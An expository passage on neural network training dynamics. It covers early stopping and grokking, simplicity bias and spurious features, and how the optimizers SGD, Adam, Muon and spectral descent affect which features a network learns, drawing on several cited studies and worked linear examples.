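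Training for longer does not always lead to generalisation. On one operation that Power and colleagues tried, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorised its training equations but did not generalise within the time allowed, even with 95% of all equations in the training set. Partway through such a run, the accuracy curves look much like those of a network that is about to grok, with near-perfect training accuracy and validation accuracy near chance, so no patience setting based on those curves can be used to distinguish the two.

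An engineer can avoid stopping too soon by fixing the length of the run in advance, saving checkpoints and choosing among them at the end, as in the comparison by Apicella and colleagues. This works only if the run is long enough for a temporary rise in error to reverse, and it can use far more computing time. That extra time will often be wasted, since practitioners consider a second descent in validation loss unusual, as Power and colleagues note. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that the related double descent with model size generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale.

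## Misleading features and the choice of optimizer

The simplest pattern that predicts the labels is sometimes the wrong one to learn. For example, one hospital's scanner may leave a mark on its images. If that hospital treats the sickest patients, the mark predicts disease in the training set but not elsewhere. Such a pattern is called a spurious feature. Whether a network relies on one depends on how strong the feature is and on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

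### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which each of several features predicts the label perfectly by itself. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs when it uses that feature alone. For their simplest feature, positive examples have values between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. For a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate across five intervals, so the boundary needs four pieces.

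One dataset combined a threshold feature with 49 of these 5-slab features. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers scrambled them, replacing their values in each test example with values from another example chosen at random. Scrambling all 49 complex features changed neither the network's predictions nor its confidence, while scrambling the simple feature reduced performance to chance. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way. The networks were able to learn the complex features, and did so with 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one from the training data.

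The result also held for images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a CIFAR-10 photograph in the bottom half. A zero always appeared above a car, and a one always appeared above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Training for longer is unlikely to help in these cases. Once the simple feature classifies every training example confidently, the gradient is close to zero and the network learns little more. But networks can fail to use complex features even when the simple one leaves errors. In another dataset, the simple feature carried no information about a tenth of the examples, so it could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the 7-slab features could still give 100%. Fully connected networks reached about 95% on new examples and did not use the slabs, even after a search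 over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. They also fitted 98% to almost 100% of the training labels, so they must have memorised most of the examples for which the simple feature was uninformative.

In the Harvard group's experiments, networks first learned linear patterns and then more complex ones that improved their predictions, whereas in this dataset the later learning was mostly memorisation. However, Shah and colleagues designed their datasets to be extreme, and they only conjecture that the same thing happens more widely.

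### Strong and weak misleading features

A linear model with two inputs shows how a misleading feature affects the choice of stopping time. Every label is +1 or −1, and the first input, which is reliable, always equals the label. The second, misleading input is +c or −c, and its sign matches the label in 95% of the training examples. Under gradient flow from zero weights, with half the mean squared error as the loss, each weight first grows in proportion to the average product of its input and the label. This average is 1 for the reliable input and 0.9c for the misleading one. Because the prediction multiplies each weight by its input, the misleading input's contribution is at first 0.9c² times as large as the reliable one's.

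If c is 0.5, this ratio is about 0.23, and the model classifies every example correctly from the start, including those where the inputs disagree. If c is 3, the ratio is 8.1, and the model misclassifies every example where the inputs disagree until about t = 3.2. The training loss has already fallen by 87% at t = 0.5. Stopping then would give a model that is 95% accurate on data like the training set, but only 50% accurate on data where the second input's sign is random.

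Early stopping therefore keeps whichever feature is stronger, whether or not it is useful. When the stronger feature is misleading, the model needs more training, because only the rare examples where the two features disagree can correct it. If the features always agree in the training data, more training doesn't help, since the loss doesn't favor one over the other. A validation set from the same source would not reveal the problem, so the engineer would need held-out examples in which the misleading feature predicts the wrong answer.

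### Adam against SGD

The square in c² arises because the size of a feature counts twice in gradient descent, once in how fast its weight grows and once in the prediction. In sign descent, each weight moves by the same amount whatever the size of its slope:

w ← w − η·sign(∇L(w)).

Adam reduces to this rule if we leave out its running averages. The table shows how much of the prediction comes from the misleading input when the two inputs always agree in training.

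| Size of misleading input, c | Gradient descent, c²/(1 + c²) | Sign descent, c/(1 + c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 67% |

Sign descent relies less than gradient descent on a strong misleading feature, but more on a weak one.

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared Adam with SGD on data with misleading features. They first considered data in which one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two, so the best boundary is bent. For two-layer ReLU networks with a simplified loss and unlimited data, they proved that gradient flow learns a straight boundary that uses only one of the two informative inputs, while sign descent learns a bent one that uses both.

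In one experiment, researchers trained a two-layer network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and twos. In the training images, every zero had a small red patch in the corner and every other digit had a green one. The researchers swapped the colours in the test images. The network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of the test images correctly, and the one trained with Adam 86%. The SGD network made the same prediction as a linear model on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

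They also used images that paired digits with photographs, in which the digit matched the label only 95% of the time. They divided the test images into four groups, by class and by whether the digit and photograph agreed. Accuracy in the worst group was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam, so both networks relied mainly on the digits. The researchers then retrained only the last layer on a balanced set of images, which raised worst-group accuracy to 71.0% with SGD and 84.7% with Adam. Even the SGD network had therefore learned a good deal about the photographs, but its original last layer gave that information too little weight.

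Adam also did better in the worst group on four standard benchmarks with spurious features, two of images and two of text. But Vasudeva and colleagues caution that richer features are not always desirable, since a preference for simple ones can help on new data from the same source.

### Muon and spectral descent

Unlike Adam, the optimizer Muon (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024, *Muon*) treats each weight matrix as a whole. Its developers report over 30% better sample efficiency. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2026) reports that recent leading open language models use it.

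Muon averages the gradient over recent steps and separates the result into modes,

G = USVᵀ,

where U and V contain the directions and S the singular values. It then sets every non-zero singular value to 1, so the update is

W ← W − η·UVᵀ.

If the gradient has two modes, with singular values 100 and 1, both have strength 1 in the update. An exact decomposition at every step would take too much computation, so Muon uses an approximation. Magakyan and colleagues note that it does not fully equalise modes with small singular values. Theorists usually study a simplified version called spectral descent, which equalises the modes exactly and does not average over steps.

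In a two-layer linear network with aligned weights and full-batch gradients, spectral descent increases both weights of every mode at the same constant speed. From a start near zero, their product grows as t² until it reaches the mode's strength λ at t = √λ. In the earlier example with strengths 2 and 1, the network finishes learning the weaker mode at t = 1, when it has learned half of the stronger one, and finishes the stronger one at t = 1.41. There are no plateaus, because the update keeps its full size near a saddle point, where the gradient is tiny. Early stopping still limits the size of the components, but there is no time at which it would give a model of approximately rank one.

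Learning all components at the same speed helps when the weaker ones matter. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) analysed a linear model trained on classes of unequal size. In one example, three classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data. By the time each method has fitted half of the most common class's component, gradient flow has fitted 30% of the rarest class's component and spectral descent has fitted 65%. Both methods end with the same weights, so spectral descent has an advantage here only if training stops early.

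The researchers saw similar differences in networks trained on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label 99% of the time. Networks trained with Muon improved on the unusual digit–colour pairs early in training, while those trained with two comparable optimizers that do not equalise modes took much longer.

### Digits with a revealing pixel

In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath found cases where equal speeds do harm. They added one bright pixel to every MNIST training image, in a position that revealed the digit. A small convolutional network could therefore learn to identify digits by either their shapes or the pixel's position. They trained it with batches of 64 images and tested it on digits without the extra pixel.

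With SGD, the network relied on shape alone for longer and reached a higher best accuracy on pixel-free images than with Muon. When the pixel was brighter, Muon did better. In the linear example, too, equal speeds make a model rely more on a weak misleading feature and less on a strong one. Adam could also do worse than SGD on this task, so its advantage in the coloured-patch experiment does not extend to all misleading features.

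In another test, the pixel indicated the wrong digit. By the end of training, the SGD network mostly classified these images by shape and the Muon network mostly by the pixel. Throughout training, a linear classifier trained on the last hidden layer could recover either answer from both networks. Any drop in accuracy on these images therefore came from the pixel's growing influence on the output, not from the networks forgetting the shapes.

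The best time to stop therefore depends on where the classifier will be used. If it will be used on images without the pixel, the best time is when accuracy on such images peaks. Accuracy on ordinary validation images, which contain the pixel, can't be used to find that time, because a network that reads only the pixel can classify them correctly.

### Seven domains with one rule

Another experiment tested whether a network finds a rule that many tasks share. It used a linear network with seven input domains and seven output domains, loosely like a model that handles text, images and sound. Each input domain had its own vectors for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network had to map each number to the same target vector in every domain. Each domain had its own input or output layer, but all signals passed through one shared hidden layer. The training data covered only 14 of the 49 combinations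 of input and output domain.

With SGD, the network gave the right output for all 49 combinations, and its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, the smallest that the task allows. With spectral descent, it memorised the 14 training combinations separately, so it fitted them just as well but failed on the others. Its hidden layer also had a considerably higher effective rank, which is a smoothed count of the singular values that are not small.

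The difference comes from how many combinations use each component. When many combinations use the same component, their gradients add up, so gradient descent strengthens it faster than a component that serves a single pair. Examples that share a gradient direction have a similar advantage. Spectral descent removes the shared component's advantage by giving every mode of the update the same size. Both runs fitted their training data, so more training would not have helped the second run.

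Dragutinović and colleagues saw a similar contrast in a small transformer that learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of different sizes. Training included steps of 2 forwards but not backwards. The model trained with SGD could still count backwards in twos, but the one trained with Muon could not. SGD's advantage disappeared, however, when the researchers changed the loss to cross-entropy, added layer normalisation or added the usual fully connected layers between the attention layers. Most language models use all three, so the experiment is weak evidence about them.

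### How small batches restore the order

Full-batch spectral descent learns all modes at once, but engineers train with small batches, whose gradients are noisy. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, showed that this noise can make spectral descent learn the modes one after another.

When the noise is large compared with the gradient, equalisation produces an average update roughly proportional to the gradient. Suppose two modes have gaps of 2 and 1 between their current and final strengths. Without noise, equalisation turns both gaps into a step of size 1. If random noise with a standard deviation of 10 is added to each gap before taking its sign, the sign is positive 58% of the time for the larger gap and 54% for the smaller one. The average steps are then 0.16 and 0.08, so the larger gap produces a step about twice as large.

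For a two-layer linear network with aligned weights, this gives

dθ/dt = √θ·(λ − θ)

after a rescaling of time. Gradient flow has θ in place of √θ. The square root makes small modes start growing sooner, so noise restores the order but not the long waits. The table shows how far each method has fitted the mode of strength 1 when it has fitted half of the mode of strength 2.

| Method | Share of weak mode fitted |
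|---|---|
| Gradient flow, starting at 0.001 | 4% |
| Spectral descent without noise | 100% |
| Spectral descent with strong noise | 31% |

Smaller starting weights would lower the first figure further but hardly change the third. Adding layers does separate the modes, because with L layers the factor √θ becomes θ^(1 − 1/L), which approaches θ as L grows. In simulations with one example per batch, the waits were longer than the two-layer formula predicts. Jacobs and Burkholz suggest this is because the formula assumes equal, independent noise on every mode, whereas noise from real batches is concentrated in a few directions.

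Noise can also change the final solution. One experiment used a 20-layer diagonal linear network and 40 training examples with 100 inputs each, only five of which mattered. Full-batch sign descent reached a low training loss but spread the weights over many inputs. With single-example batches or added noise, sign descent recovered the five relevant inputs. In a two-layer network, the noise helped, but sign descent did not recover those inputs exactly.

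For larger models, the evidence concerns complexity at the end of training. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet with Muon had weight matrices of lower effective rank when the batches were smaller. The effective rank of the matrix that compares image patches in the attention layers rose by roughly 42% from the smallest batch size (256 images) to the largest (6,144). Validation accuracy tended to fall as the batches grew.

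The effect was much smaller in a language model with 162 million weights, trained on 3.2 billion tokens. Quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by 0.6% with a fixed learning rate and by 0.3% when the learning rate grew in proportion. Accuracy fell from 40.8% to 40.2% with the fixed learning rate and did not change with the scaled one. The larger batches also meant a quarter as many updates, which could itself affect the rank. None of these measurements shows which features the models learned first.

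The noise does not always restore what spectral descent loses, either. Muon and spectral descent still behaved differently from SGD in the pixel experiment, which used batches of 64 images, and in the seven-domain task, which used batches of just 14 examples. The theory requires noise that is large compared with the gradient, and those batches may not have produced enough.

A higher effective rank can also be beneficial. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports that Muon's features withstand corrupted inputs better than those of Adam or SGD and are more useful for new tasks. It links their usefulness for new tasks to a higher effective rank. That study compares the hidden activations of models trained with different optimizers, while Jacobs and Burkholz compare the weights of models trained with different batch sizes, so both results can be true. A varied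 set of features is useful when a later task may need any of them. For the seven-domain task, four dimensions are enough, and the higher rank was a sign of memorisation.

### Simplicity from the architecture

Simplicity may also come from the network itself. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argued that most settings of a network's weights produce simple functions, so almost any training method would find one. They studied a small ReLU network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, for which there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. If random weights made all of these equally likely, ten billion random networks would almost certainly all produce different functions.

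Some functions came up repeatedly. The researchers estimated from the shape of the distribution that the probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude. All the common functions were simple, meaning that a standard compression method could shorten each one's list of 128 outputs. A four-layer convolutional network with random weights showed a similar bias on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

To get from random weights to trained networks, they assumed that SGD samples almost uniformly from the weights that fit the training data. They also noted that networks predict well when trained with Adam or even without gradients, and that full gradient descent and SGD differ by at most a few percentage points. Shah and colleagues' results are compatible with this view, since their networks did not use the complex features under several optimizers.

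The optimizer comparisons show that the architecture can't fully explain which solution a network learns. In the seven-domain task, the same network reached a low-rank solution with SGD and a higher-rank one with spectral descent, so the two methods can't both have sampled uniformly from the solutions. A general preference for functions with short descriptions also doesn't easily explain the pixel experiment. Reading the position of one pixel is a much simpler rule than recognising handwritten shapes, yet the SGD network relied mainly on the shapes until the pixel became bright enough.

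The architecture may well explain why networks trained in so many ways predict well at all, while the optimizer and the strength of each feature help determine which of several workable rules a network uses. Which rule the network uses matters more for early stopping. The distribution of functions under random weights does not show the order in which training reaches them, so it cannot be used to choose a stopping time.
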